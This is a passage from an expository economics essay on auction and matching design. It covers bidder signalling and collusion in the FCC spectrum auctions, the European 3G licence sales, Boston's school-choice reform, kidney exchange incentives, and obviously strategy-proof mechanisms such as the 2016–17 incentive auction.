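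Cramton and Schwartz searched all 23,157 bids and found 37 episodes of retaliation, 23 of which involved coded digits. In 19 episodes the signalling bidder got the licence it wanted. They stress that their evidence is circumstantial and some patterns may be coincidence.

The cost to the government is hard to estimate. Cramton and Schwartz put the loss on licences that bidders won after signalling at $12 million to $18 million, in an auction that raised over $2 billion. The total may be higher, because a threat can deter rivals without being carried out. In the two blocks of spectrum open to all firms, the six bidders that signalled regularly paid about $2.50 per person covered, compared with $4.34 for other bidders. Part of this gap comes from Sprint, which did not signal and paid unusually high prices. After adjusting for Sprint and for differences between markets, the figures are $3.06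 and $4.41. In the block open only to small firms, where competition was stronger, the two groups paid almost the same on average. The six may simply have been better at finding bargains, but the results fit the view that signalling works best where there are few rivals.

In 1997 the FCC stopped bidders from choosing the exact digits of their bids and required them to pick from preset increments. This prevented coded bids, but bidders could still retaliate without a code. In the same 1996–97 auction, NextWave outbid NorthCoast for Canton, Ohio. NorthCoast responded in the next round by bidding on Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, where NextWave had held the high bid for over a hundred rounds, and the timing made its meaning clear. NextWave recovered Harrisburg at a higher price and left Canton to NorthCoast. Cramton and Schwartz therefore recommended attracting more competition.

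### Demand reduction and default

Bidders can keep prices low without signalling to each other. A firm may bid for fewer licences than it wants, because bidding up the price of one more also raises what it pays for the others. This is called demand reduction, and Fox and Bajari compare it to a monopolist cutting output to raise its price.

Cramton and Schwartz analyse a case with two identical items and two bidders. Each bidder values the two items equally, and its value per item is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The price rises from zero until the bidders want no more than two items between them, and both items sell at that price. Suppose your value is $80 per item and your rival is bidding for only one. If you also settle for one, the auction ends immediately and you make $80. If you hold out for both, you must wait until the price reaches your rival's value. Averaged over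 your rival's possible values, your profit is then 80²/100 = $64. For any value *v* below $100, *v*²/100 is less than *v*, so settling is always more profitable. Both bidders settle immediately, the seller receives nothing, and one item goes to the bidder who values it less. Since neither bidder needs to make an agreement or a threat, a ban on collusion would not prevent this.

The FCC let winners of the C block, a set of mobile-phone licences, pay in generous instalments. All the major bidders defaulted and declared bankruptcy, and lawsuits tied up the spectrum for years. Klemperer explains that when defaulting costs little, bidders are in effect buying an option on the licence. Suppose a licence is equally likely to be worth $150 million or $10 million. A firm that must pay its bid should offer at most $80 million. A firm that can walk away from a $5 million deposit can offer almost $145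 million, because it will pay only if the licence proves valuable. A low penalty for default therefore favours the firms least likely to pay. The FCC ended the instalment plans.

### Bidding for packages

Spectrum licences raised the same difficulty as married doctors' jobs in the residency match, since the value of one depended on getting another. Roth gives the example of a bidder for whom licences A and B are worth $100 million each if it wins both, but only $50 million each alone. If it bids $80 million for each and then loses B to a rival at $110 million, it pays $80 million for a licence worth $50 million. To avoid this "exposure problem", a cautious bidder may bid too little, even when it should win both.

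One remedy is to let firms bid for packages of licences, which they win whole or not at all. But this creates a threshold problem for small bidders. Suppose a national firm bids $100 million for a package of two regional licences. Two local firms value their own regions at $60 million each and have so far bid $40 million each. Together they could beat the national bid, but they would have to add $20 million just to match it, and each would prefer the other to pay. If both wait, the national firm wins licences that are worth more to the local firms.

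A theoretical solution already existed in the mechanisms of Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, which charge each winner for the loss it imposes on the other bidders. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020) explains how a bidder could cheat such a mechanism. Suppose one firm would pay $2 million for licenses A and B together and nothing for either alone. Its rival would pay $1 million for both or half a million for one. If both are honest, the first firm wins the pair and pays $1 million. But the rival can bid $2 million for A in its own name and $2 million for B under a false one. Both bids win, and the formula charges nothing for either license, because removing either bid would leave the other bidders with the same $2 million of value they already get. Honest reporting is safe in this mechanism only if the seller knows who is behind each bid.

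Package bidding also raised practical worries. Twelve licences can form 4,095 packages, and finding the best combination of bids can overwhelm a computer in the worst cases, though typical cases are manageable. Bidders might evade the activity rule by "parking" bids on packages that had no chance of winning. No package auction of this kind had taken place, so the FCC relied on experiments. In one, the ordinary simultaneous auction became less efficient as the value of combining licences grew, while a package auction remained efficient but took many more rounds.

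The FCC's rules for an auction planned for 2002 let each bidder bid on at most twelve packages, a limit based on a proposal by Milgrom. Roth describes the limit as a cautious compromise that the FCC could relax as it gained confidence. Britain adopted a fuller form of package bidding in 2008, and many countries followed. That format removes the exposure problem, but the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that it does not make honest bidding the best strategy. A bidder can sometimes raise a rival's price with a bid that has little effect on its own result.

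### Klemperer's critique and the European auctions

Klemperer, who advised the British government on its spectrum auction, argues that most auction theory matters little for auction design. He says designers should worry first about attracting bidders and preventing collusion, as any industry regulator would. His main evidence is the European sale of third-generation (3G) mobile-phone licences, which he describes in *How (Not) to Run Auctions* (Klemperer, 2001).

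| Country | Date | On offer | Bidders | Revenue per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | March–April 2000 | 5 licences | 13 | €650 |
| Netherlands | July 2000 | 5 licences | 6 | €170 |
| Germany | July–August 2000 | 12 blocks | 7 | €615 |
| Italy | October 2000 | 5 licences | 6 | €240 |
| Austria | November 2000 | 12 blocks | 6 | €100 |
| Switzerland | November–December 2000 | 4 licences | 4 | €20 |
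| Belgium | March 2001 | 4 licences | 3 | €45 |
| Greece | July 2001 | 4 licences | 3 | €45 |
| Denmark | September 2001 | 4 licences | 5 | €95 |

Britain had four established operators and five licences, and no firm could win more than one. At least one newcomer had to win, so nine newcomers entered. The Netherlands copied Britain's ascending auction but had five established operators for its five licences. In an ascending auction a strong firm can always outbid a weaker one, so newcomers saw little chance of winning, and the best of them partnered with established operators. The one remaining newcomer, Versatel, stopped bidding after a rival, Telfort, threatened to sue it for damages. The government did not punish Telfort, perhaps because excluding it would have ended the auction immediately.

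In the week before Switzerland's auction, mergers and joint bids reduced the number of bidders from nine to four, and four licences sold for little more than a very low minimum price. Austria offered twelve blocks to six firms, and the largest had told the press that it would be satisfied with two if the others did the same. Bidding stopped soon after it began, with each firm getting two blocks.

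Licences also lost value as European telecom shares fell by over a third between the British and Swiss auctions. Klemperer estimates that every sale in 2000 could still have raised more than €300 per person, citing forecasts, share prices and the winners' delight. Denmark is a useful comparison because it sold late and, like the Netherlands, had as many established operators as licences. Its auction designers had read Klemperer's work and chose sealed bids, which give weaker firms some chance of winning. A newcomer displaced an established operator, and revenue was almost double what most analysts expected.

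The theorists behind the American auctions accept part of this argument. Milgrom wrote in 2004 that the definition of the licences can matter more than the auction rules. In his Nobel lecture, *Auction Research Evolving* (Milgrom, 2020), he defends unrealistic models because they isolate forces that a more detailed model would hide, but says that designers must then adapt the rules to each setting. The British and Dutch auctions support his point, since nearly the same rules succeeded in one country and failed in the other. Klemperer's stronger claim, that finer theory hardly matters, is easier to defend in Europe than in America. No European bidder could win more than one licence in a country, so assembling a package of licences was a much smaller problem than in an American auction of more than a thousand.

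### California's electricity market

Good rules for one part of a market can also fail because of the rules for other parts. In California, economists designed some parts of a new electricity market while others stayed under regulation, an arrangement Roth calls an "unworkable hybrid". Wholesale prices could rise freely, but regulators fixed the prices that utilities charged consumers. When wholesale prices climbed far above the regulated ones, the utilities came close to bankruptcy.

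### Why the FCC could repair its rules

By early 2002 the FCC had held more than two dozen simultaneous auctions and made many small changes along the way. It later applied what it had learned to harder problems, including the auction of 2016 and 2017 that bought spectrum back from television stations. It could revise its rules because exploits left evidence. The FCC published every bid with the bidder's name, which had let bidders send codes in the digits of their bids but also let investigators find them. Threats that nobody had to carry out left much less evidence, and Cramton and Schwartz could only infer their effect from prices.

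Revising the rules also helped only if there was another auction to use them in. The FCC kept selling licences, but each European government sold its 3G licences once, while many of the same companies bid in one country after another. Klemperer observes that the only auctions that succeeded from the seller's point of view were the first of their type. The British format worked until firms learned to form joint ventures before the bidding, and the German format worked until they learned to divide the blocks among themselves. Testing and revising rules protects a designer only if she learns from each round at least as fast as the participants do.

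## School choice and kidney exchange from 2003: making misreporting unprofitable

The FCC had to keep revising its auction rules because bidders kept finding ways to exploit them. A strategy-proof rule avoids this problem because nobody can gain by misreporting. Public school admissions gave economists a chance to use such rules, because a family reports only a ranked list of schools. New York City adopted a nearly strategy-proof rule for its high schools in 2003–04, and Boston voted for one in 2005.

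### The old Boston rule

*Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) describes the rule that Boston gave up. Each family ranked up to five schools. Each school gave priority to children with a sibling there and, for half the seats, to children who lived within walking distance. A lottery broke ties. The algorithm first gave each school's seats to the students who had ranked it first, in order of priority. These assignments were final. It then offered any remaining seats to students who had ranked the school second, and so on down the lists.

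Suppose three students apply to three schools with one seat each.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace's preferences | Oak | Elm | Ash |
| Hugo's preferences | Oak | Elm | Ash |
| Iris's preferences | Oak | Elm | Ash |
| Priority at Oak | Iris | Grace | Hugo |
| Priority at Elm | Grace | Hugo | Iris |

If all three families are honest, Iris gets Oak in the first round. Grace gets Elm in the second because she has priority there, and Hugo is left with Ash. But Hugo's parents can see that he has no chance at Oak, so they rank Elm first, and he gets it in the first round. Grace's family ranked honestly, but Elm is full when the algorithm reaches her second choice, so she goes to Ash despite having the highest priority at Elm. Under deferred acceptance, Elm would hold Hugo's application only until Grace's arrived, so his parents' tactic would achieve nothing.

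The tactic also improves the district's statistics. Two of the three students now get the school they listed first, although only Iris gets the one she wanted most. In 2001–02, between 77% and 86% of Boston's students, depending on the grade, received their stated first choice. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues compare the city to a patient with high blood pressure, which is dangerous but has no obvious symptoms.

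### Evidence that families gamed the rule

In its guide, the district told parents who wanted a better chance of their first choice to "consider choosing less popular schools". The West Zone Parents Group, which had about 180 members, recommended that families either rank an undersubscribed school first, or rank a popular school first and a safe one second.

The second tactic showed in families' rankings. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues counted 151 families that ranked the Lyndon, a popular elementary school, first and only 45 that ranked it second. At the Quincy, 187 ranked it first and 35 second. First-choice applicants filled every seat at both schools, so ranking either one second was futile. The counts could also reflect sincere preferences, since a family might want one excellent school and otherwise the nearest. But when the economists asked sceptical officials whether every family near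 the Lyndon ranked it first, the officials said of course not, because nobody could get in without priority.

Other families made mistakes that hurt their chances. Among elementary applicants, 391 ranked two oversubscribed schools first and second and had no priority at the first beyond a lottery number. Of these, 29% got no school on their list. The district sent such students to the nearest school with room, which usually had lower test scores than the schools they had asked for. For 159 unassigned elementary students, one at a time, the economists deleted the oversubscribed schools from the top of the student's list and reran the algorithm. This would have given 64% of them a school they had listed. The figure overstates what better advice could do for everyone at once, because each student who gained a seat would have taken it from another student.

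### Honesty in the laboratory

Nobody knew Boston families' true preferences, so researchers could not tell from the lists how common misreporting was. In *School choice*, Chen and Sönmez (2006) created known preferences by paying each participant between $1 and $16, depending on the school where she got a place. They recruited 432 students in sessions of 36, with 36 places at seven schools in each session. Each participant had priority at one school, knew only her own payoffs and submitted a single list.

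The experiment compared the Boston rule with two strategy-proof rules, deferred acceptance and top trading cycles, the second of which lets students trade priorities. In some sessions payoffs reflected school quality and distance, so many participants wanted the same places, while in others payoffs were random.

| Rule | Honest lists, realistic payoffs | Honest lists, random payoffs |
|---|---|---|
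| Boston | 14% | 28% |
| Deferred acceptance | 72% | 56% |
| Top trading cycles | 50% | 43% |

Under the Boston rule, 70.8% of participants got the school they had listed first, but only 28.5% got their true favourite. School districts had been citing the share of students who got their first listed choice as evidence of success.

Many participants still misreported under the two strategy-proof rules, deferred acceptance and top trading cycles, although they could not gain by it. Which of the two rules produces more honest reporting also depends on what people know. Chen, Liang and Sönmez (2016), in *School choice under complete information*, repeated the experiment with participants who knew everyone's payoffs, and this time top trading cycles produced more honest reporting than deferred acceptance.

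### Boston changes its rule

In May 2005 Boston's superintendent, Thomas Payzant, recommended deferred acceptance, and in July the School Committee adopted it unanimously. A community task force had earlier preferred top trading cycles. Under that rule, two children can swap if each has priority at the school the other wants. Both families gain, but a third child may lose a seat to someone with lower priority. Payzant said that sibling priority should perhaps not be tradable, and that the trading would be harder to explain to parents.

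Families used to the Boston rule might keep strategising for years after it was replaced. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues therefore ran deferred acceptance on the lists that families had submitted under the Boston rule. Deferred acceptance gave 73.7% of elementary applicants the school they had listed first, compared with 77.9% under the Boston rule, so a slow change in behaviour would do little damage.

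Honest lists would also help the district with its planning. Boston was considering new boundaries for its school zones, but officials could not tell from strategic lists which schools families wanted.

### The fairness argument

Payzant's staff argued that a strategy-proof rule "levels the playing field" between parents who strategise well and parents who do not. Pathak and Sönmez (2008) proved a formal version of this claim in *Leveling the Playing Field*. Their model contains sincere families, who always rank honestly, and sophisticated families, who choose the best list given what everyone else submits. In equilibrium, the Boston rule works as if each sincere student had lower priority than every sophisticated student at every school except her first choice, which is how Grace lost Elm to Hugo.

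Sophisticated students do at least as well in their best equilibrium under the Boston rule as under deferred acceptance. This may explain why the leader of the West Zone Parents Group spoke against the reform at a public hearing and asked for more information for parents instead. The model also implies that a sincere family may gain by learning to strategise, but families that already strategise cannot gain from its doing so.

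Not every honest family gains from the reform. Under the Boston rule, a sincere student moves ahead of other sincere students who rank her favourite school lower than she does. In *Playing on a Level Field*, Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020) found that in large random markets where schools give many students the same priority, many honest students prefer the Boston rule and many others prefer deferred acceptance. The fairness argument is therefore best read as the claim that deferred acceptance protects families from losing a place because they failed to strategise, though they may lose one for other reasons.

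### What strategy-proofness costs

New York's algorithm places more than 90,000 students a year, and many of its schools rank large groups of applicants equally. A lottery breaks these ties, and the algorithm treats the lottery order as if it were the school's own preference. *Strategy-proofness versus Efficiency in Matching with Indifferences* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth, 2009) shows how this can block a swap that would harm no student.

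In a version of their example, three schools have one seat each. Jo wants Mill, then Hill, then Park. Kai and Lena both want Hill, then Mill, then Park. Mill ranks Kai above Jo and Jo above Lena. Hill ranks all three equally, and its lottery puts Jo first, Lena second and Kai third.

1. Jo applies to Mill, and Kai and Lena apply to Hill. Hill holds Lena's application and rejects Kai.
2. Kai applies to Mill and displaces Jo.
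3. Jo applies to Hill and displaces Lena. Mill turns Lena down too, and she ends up at Park.

Jo is now at Hill and Kai at Mill, and each prefers the other's school. If they swapped, Lena would be no worse off. The swap also wouldn't create a blocking pair, because Mill ranks Lena below Jo and Hill ranks all three equally.

But suppose the district always made such swaps and Jo's true second choice is Park. If she lists her choices honestly, Kai displaces her from Mill and she goes to Park. Lena keeps Hill, so there is no swap to make. If Jo instead lists Hill second, she gets Hill, swaps with Kai and ends up at Mill, her favourite, so the swapping rule rewards her for lying. The paper proves more generally that no strategy-proof rule can make some students better off than New York's algorithm does without ever making others worse off.

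Using New York's lists from 2006–07, the economists found that swaps could have given about 1,500 students, or 1.9%, a school they preferred without harming any other student or creating a blocking pair. Another 4,300 could have gained if the district had also allowed blocking pairs. In Boston, swaps that created no blocking pairs would have helped only six or seven elementary students, and allowing blocking pairs would have helped almost nobody.

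Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues reply that these gains might disappear under a rule that tried to capture them. They could calculate the 1,500 only because New York's rule had given most students a reason to rank honestly. Students would submit different lists under a rule that made the swaps, and nobody knew how those lists would differ. Giving up stability would also leave nearly 35,000 students in blocking pairs, mostly with programmes that rank their applicants and might make their own arrangements. This had happened in New York before the reform, when a school with 100 places might declare only 40 and fill the rest outside the system.

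Some economists think the case against the Boston rule was overstated. *Ex Ante Efficiency in School Choice Mechanisms*, by Clayton Featherstone and Muriel Niederle, describes a symmetric setting in which honesty can be an equilibrium under the Boston rule. Students then get better places than under deferred acceptance, both in theory and in the laboratory. In *School Admissions Reform in Chicago and England* (2013), Pathak and Sönmez reply that such comparisons depend on the details of the setting, and they attribute this fragility to the Boston rule. The rule's results also depend on how families learn. According to *Best Response Dynamics in the Boston Mechanism* (2022), families who respond to past admission cut-offs reach the deferred acceptance outcome if they begin optimistic, but if they begin pessimistic, they may cycle among assignments that are worse for some students and better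 for none.

### Less manipulable rules

Some districts have replaced one manipulable rule with another. In 2009 about 14,000 students applied for 3,040 seats at Chicago's nine selective high schools under a form of the Boston rule. Before announcing the results, officials noticed that the rule was rejecting students with high test scores because of the order they had listed schools in. They asked all applicants to submit new lists under a different rule, which went through students in order of their scores and assigned each one to the school she had ranked highest among those with seats left.

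A student who listed Northside first and Whitney Young second could now miss Northside and still get Whitney Young if her score was high enough. But families could list only four schools, so the new rule was not strategy-proof either. A student whose four favourites were all likely to fill before her turn could gain by replacing one of them with a safer school.

Pathak and Sönmez developed a way to compare such rules. One rule is at least as manipulable as another if, in every situation where somebody could gain by misreporting under the second rule, somebody could also gain under the first. It is more manipulable if there is also a situation where somebody could gain by misreporting only under the first rule. By this definition, Chicago's old rule was more manipulable than its new one. The definition doesn't account for how many people can gain or how much, so a less manipulable rule may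 still let some people gain a lot by misreporting.

England went further in 2007 and banned rules that prioritize children by the order in which their parents list schools. The education secretary, Alan Johnson, complained that such rules forced parents to play an "admissions game". As far as Pathak and Sönmez could tell, neither Chicago nor England acted on economists' advice, which suggests that theorists are not the only people who object to gaming.

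### Strategy-proofness in the large

Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish proposed a standard for large markets called strategy-proofness in the large. A mechanism meets it if the most a participant can expect to gain by misreporting shrinks towards zero as the number of participants grows. This must hold whenever she treats the others' reports as independent draws from a distribution in which every report is possible, whatever that distribution is.

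Government bond auctions illustrate the difference this makes. In a uniform-price auction, all winners pay the same market-clearing price. With two bidders, as in the example of demand reduction, asking for one item instead of two can cut the price to zero, but with thousands of bidders, one person's demand hardly affects the price, so she loses almost nothing by reporting it honestly. In an auction where winners pay their own bids, a bidder who values a bond at $100 and expects bids above $90 to win saves almost $10 by bidding just over $90, however many rivals she has. Milton Friedman argued for the uniform-price format in 1960, and Pathak and Sönmez note that his argument can be formalized using either their own standard or Azevedo and Budish's.

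The Boston rule fails the test because, even in a city with a hundred times as many students and seats, popular schools would still fill in the first round, and a family with little chance at one would still waste its first choice by naming it. Deferred acceptance passes for students because it is strategy-proof for them in a market of any size. The test is most useful for rules such as the uniform-price auction, which reward misreporting only when a participant is large enough to influence the result. Passing it doesn't show that a rule makes misreporting unprofitable in a small market, such as a spectrum auction with six bidders.

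### Rules that do not depend on beliefs

A mechanism that is merely incentive-compatible may work only if the designer knows what participants believe about one another. For example, Myerson's repaired bargaining rule makes honesty worthwhile for a seller who thinks the buyer is equally likely to value the object at $20 or $100. If the seller instead puts the chance of a $100 buyer at 60%, he expects 0.4 × 5/6 × 20 + 0.6 × 50 = $36.67 from honestly reporting $0, and 0.6 × 5/6 × 80 = $40 from claiming $80. A small change in his beliefs makes lying profitable under the same rule.

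Robert Wilson, who helped design the FCC's auction, objected in 1987 to theories that relied on such knowledge. Li quotes his view that theorists should study trading rules that "presumably are really common knowledge". Participants can all read the rules of an auction, but a designer rarely knows what each bidder thinks about the others, or what each thinks the others think. Wilson hoped game theory would progress by assuming less and less knowledge of these beliefs. Economists call this position the Wilson doctrine.

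Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris made it precise in *Robust Mechanism Design* (2005). They required honesty to be an equilibrium whatever participants believe about one another's types, about one another's beliefs, and so on. They proved that in a broad class of settings this is equivalent to a much simpler requirement, that each participant must still want to be honest after learning everyone else's type, provided that the others are honest too. The bargaining rule fails this requirement because a seller who knew he faced a $100 buyer would lie.

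When each person's preferences depend only on her own type, as when a family knows which school it wants, the simpler requirement is the same as strategy-proofness. The two differ when one person's information affects what something is worth to another. A bidder for an oil field may rely on her rivals' geological reports, so a false report can lead her to make a bad purchase even if she reports honestly. Bergemann and Morris's requirement protects her against wrong beliefs about her rivals, but not against their lies. A designer therefore has to know whose information affects whose preferences before she can tell how much protection a robust rule gives.

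### Kidney exchange: when the hospitals became players

Many people with failing kidneys have a relative who would donate one but is not compatible. In a kidney exchange, two or more such pairs swap donors. American law forbids buying organs, so prices cannot match donors to patients. Roth recounts in *Al Roth's Game Theory, Experimental Economics, and Market Design Page* how he, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver helped surgeons found the New England Program for Kidney Exchange in 2005. Two years later Congress clarified that exchanges are legal, including those with more than two pairs.

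The first designs aimed to make it safe for patients and their surgeons to report each pair's medical information honestly. As exchanges grew to include many hospitals, Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues raised a new concern that transplant centres might withhold pairs they could match internally. Itai Ashlagi and Roth later reported that some hospitals had begun to do this, enrolling only their hard-to-match pairs.

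A small example shows why a hospital might withhold pairs. North Hospital has two pairs, N1 and N2, that can swap with each other. South Hospital has two pairs, S1 and S2, that cannot. But N1's donor can give to S1's patient, S1's donor to S2's patient, and S2's donor to N1's patient. If both hospitals enrol all their pairs, an exchange that maximises transplants chooses this three-way swap, which gives North one transplant and leaves N2's patient without a kidney. If North withholds both pairs and swaps them itself, it gets two transplants, but the total falls from three to two. North has then misreported by not disclosing its pairs, even if every patient and surgeon described the medical facts truthfully.

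One remedy is a participation constraint, which guarantees each hospital at least as many transplants as it could arrange alone. In the example, this results in one fewer transplant, because the exchange must let N1 and N2 swap. Ashlagi and Roth found that in large pools the guarantee usually reduces the number of transplants only slightly, since there are many other ways to match the remaining pairs, while many transplants could be lost without it.

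New York's designers had faced a similar problem when schools hid seats. A proof that students cannot gain by misreporting their preferences does not show that schools cannot gain by misreporting their capacity. The same gap exists in kidney exchange, where a proof about patients does not cover hospitals' reports of their patient-donor pairs. Designers can make misreporting unprofitable when they can identify who is reporting and what they are reporting.

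## Simple rules: why people misplay mechanisms in which honesty is best

The reforms of the doctors' match and of school admissions were based on the assumption that people would rank their options honestly once lying could not help them. In Chen and Sönmez's experiment, more than a quarter of the subjects had misreported their preferences under deferred acceptance, which cast doubt on this assumption. But those subjects had only just learned the rule and stood to lose only a few dollars. Economists later found similar mistakes among people who were choosing their careers.

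### Mistakes outside the laboratory

Some graduating doctors say they rank hospitals strategically, even though they are well educated, the result matters greatly to them, and the NRMP tells them to rank hospitals in their true order. *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Rees-Jones, 2016) surveyed students at 23 medical schools who had just submitted their lists, and 17% said that the lists did not match their true preferences. This figure probably overstates the confusion, because only 5% said they had chosen their lists strategically. Another 11% gave some other reason, often a partner or a location, and may have ranked honestly given everything they cared about.

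Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, avoided this ambiguity by choosing the participants' preferences for them. They asked 1,714 students from the 2017 match to rank five imaginary residency programmes, where a place at the best paid $50 and a place at the worst paid $7.50. The students knew that the task used the NRMP's algorithm, to which they had recently submitted their real lists. Even so, 23% left programmes out or put them in the wrong order. These students earned $18.20 on average, compared with $22.80 for the rest. Part of the gap arose because students who were randomly assigned low test scores made more mistakes.

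Distrust of the NRMP cannot explain much of this, since 97% of the students trusted it to run its algorithm honestly. Some seem to have believed they should list an attainable programme first, as families did under the old Boston rule. Students who had read the NRMP's advice were 12 percentage points more likely to rank honestly, but those who look for advice may also be more careful in other ways.

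Real lists can also reveal mistakes when one option is plainly better than another. In Israel's match for graduate psychology programmes, applicants rank funded and unfunded places in the same programme separately. Funding brings money and prestige and carries no obligations. In *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer examined 704 lists that included an unfunded place in a programme that also offered funded ones. In 137 of them (19.5%), the applicant had ranked the unfunded place above the funded one or left the funded one out. The organisers had explained repeatedly, including in a public lecture, that honesty was safe.

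*Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment* (Shorrer and Sóvágó, 2023) found that 11% of college applicants in Hungary passed up a free chance of a tuition waiver. Between 12% and 19% of these choices affected the result, costing the applicant $6,600 on average.

People make such mistakes more often when they expect the mistakes to do them less harm. *Dominated choices under deferred acceptance mechanism*, a later paper by the same economists (Shorrer and Sóvágó, 2024), reports that Hungarian applicants made more of these mistakes when waivers became harder to get. An applicant with no chance of a waiver loses nothing by leaving the waiver off her list. But she may misjudge her chances, and a strategy-proof rule is meant to make such guesses unnecessary.

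### Two auctions that theory treats as one

In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left, and she pays the price at which her last rival quit. Vickrey pointed out that this is equivalent to his sealed-bid auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Choosing when to quit is like choosing a bid. Honesty is the best strategy in both auctions, so both should produce the same prices.

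Levin, Kagel and Harstad (1987), in *Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values*, tested this in a laboratory. Each subject knew what the prize was worth to her, and the winner received that amount minus the price in cash. Subjects played the same type of auction 30 times. According to Li, 76% of the ascending auctions ended at the predicted price, the second-highest value, compared with at most 20% of the sealed-bid auctions. Sealed-bid prices were still too high at the end of the 30 rounds.

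That experiment compared only two groups of subjects in each format. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li 2017) repeated it with 18 groups in each. The price was 31 percentage points more likely to fall within $2 of the prediction in the ascending auction than in the other format. To test whether familiarity with ascending auctions explained the gap, Li also ran an unusual version of each format, in which the winner had to beat the second-highest bid by a random amount of up to $3. The gap was still 28 points.

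### Obvious strategy-proofness

Li's explanation is that people find it hard to reason case by case. Suppose a bidder values an item at $40 and must submit a sealed bid. If she bids $40, she might lose and get nothing. If she bids $50, she might win at $30 and make a profit of $10. If she considers only these outcomes, she may be tempted to bid $50. To see that this is a mistake, she has to compare the two bids separately for each bid her rivals might make.

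In an ascending auction, a bidder who values the item at $40 can see that she should stay in until the price reaches $40, without reasoning through what others might bid. Suppose the price is $30. If she stays in, planning to quit at $40, she will either win at a profit or get nothing. If she quits now, she certainly gets nothing. Once the price passes $40, staying in can only bring her a loss if she wins, or nothing if she quits later.

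A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if, at the point where honest play and any deviation first diverge, the worst possible result of staying honest is at least as good as the best possible result of deviating. The table shows this test applied to the same bidder.

| Her decision | Worst result of honest play | Best result of deviating |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed bid: bid $40, or deviate to $50 | $0 | $40, if her rivals bid nothing |
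| Ascending auction at $30: stay, or deviate by quitting | $0 | $0 |
| Ascending auction at $41: quit, or deviate by staying | $0 | $0 |

The ascending auction passes and the sealed-bid auction fails, although both are strategy-proof.

Li proved that a participant can see that honesty is best in such a mechanism from a partial description of it. She needs to know what choices she may face and what might happen to her after each one, but not how the result depends on other people's moves. This is not enough in a sealed-bid auction, where she would know only that she will either win at a price no higher than her bid or pay nothing. That description also fits an auction in which the winner pays the third-highest bid, and there she can have a reason to bid above her value. In an ascending auction, staying until the price reaches $40 is best under any rules that fit the description.

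### Planning ahead and guessing beliefs

Some obviously strategy-proof mechanisms are still hard to play. When White can force a win in chess, the winning strategy passes Li's test because it guarantees the best possible outcome. But players often miss such wins because finding them requires planning many moves ahead.

Random priority is much easier. People take turns in a random order, and each picks one of the remaining items. In an experiment with four players and four prizes, Li found that 93% of games ended as predicted. That share fell to 64% when players instead submitted ranked lists in advance. Some economists attribute the difference to a dislike of disappointment rather than to confusion.

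Pycia and Troyan (2023), in *A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design*, turned this difference into a formal criterion. They model a participant who can foresee only some of her later decisions. Her plan must do at least as well as any deviation, whatever happens beyond the decisions she can foresee, including what she does herself. A bidder in an ascending auction needs to look only one step ahead. At a price of $1, she can plan to stay in now and quit at $2. She cannot lose money this way and might earn $39, whereas quitting now earns nothing. At $2 she makes a new plan to quit at $3, and so on up to $40. A shop's fixed price is simpler still, because the buyer makes only one decision.

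A third difficulty is guessing what other people believe. Suppose a seller and a buyer each write down a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high. The seller's best price depends on what she expects the buyer to write, which depends on what he expects her to write, and so on. If instead she names a price and he can only accept or refuse, he should accept any price up to his value. She then needs to think about his value but not about his beliefs. For example, if the object costs her $20 to make and she thinks he is equally likely to value it at $50 or $100, asking $50 earns her $30 for certain, while asking $100 earns an average of 0.5 × $80 = $40.

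Tilman Börgers and Jiangtao Li (a different economist from Shengwu Li) call a mechanism strategically simple if every participant can choose well using only beliefs about other people's preferences. Every strategy-proof mechanism meets this standard. So does a seller's take-it-or-leave-it offer, even though her best price depends on the buyer's value.

### The incentive auction of 2016 and 2017

The FCC used an obviously strategy-proof rule when it bought spectrum from television stations to sell to mobile-phone companies. It made each station an opening offer for its broadcasting rights. The station could continue or quit, which meant staying on the air without payment. If it continued, the FCC either bought its rights at the current price or made a lower offer. An owner who valued the rights at $20 million only had to continue while the offer was above that amount and quit when it fell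 below.

The FCC's task was much harder. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains that the stations going off the air would free different channels in different places. To clear the same channels nationwide, the FCC had to move the remaining stations to new ones, and two stations with overlapping audiences could not share a channel. Before lowering a station's offer, its software therefore checked whether that station would still fit alongside those that had already left the auction and would stay on the air.

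Suppose a region has one channel left for two stations that would interfere with each other. The FCC makes both owners falling offers for their rights until one quits at $30 million and takes the channel. The other station no longer fits, so its offer stops falling and the FCC buys its rights for about $30 million. As in Vickrey's auction, the seller's own value does not set the price.

The real problem involved up to 3,000 stations and 2.7 million pairs that could not share a channel. Most owners could not check that the software worked correctly, but they did not need to check it to know when to quit. The quality of the software still mattered to the government. *Assessing Economic Outcomes in Simulated Reverse Clock Auctions for Radio Spectrum* (2017) found in simulations that this kind of auction was very efficient, but that a poor checking program could make it much more costly and less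 efficient. If a program overlooks a workable arrangement, the price stops falling too soon.

According to Benton's *The Incentive Auction "By the Numbers"* (2017), the winning stations received $10.05 billion, including $304 million for one station. Epstein, an FCC official, put the number of winning stations at 175, of which 145 agreed to go off the air. Mobile-phone companies bid $19.8 billion for the spectrum in a linked auction. That total reflects demand for spectrum, so it is not evidence that the simple rule for stations worked. The rule guarantees that honesty is best only for owners who treat each station separately. An owner of several stations might withdraw one early so that it takes up a channel and raises the price of the others, which is the seller's version of demand reduction.

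### What obviously strategy-proof rules cannot do

Designers often can't use obviously strategy-proof mechanisms, because few outcomes are compatible with them. For example, Li proved that with three or more people, no such mechanism can carry out top trading cycles, the rule that lets students trade priorities.

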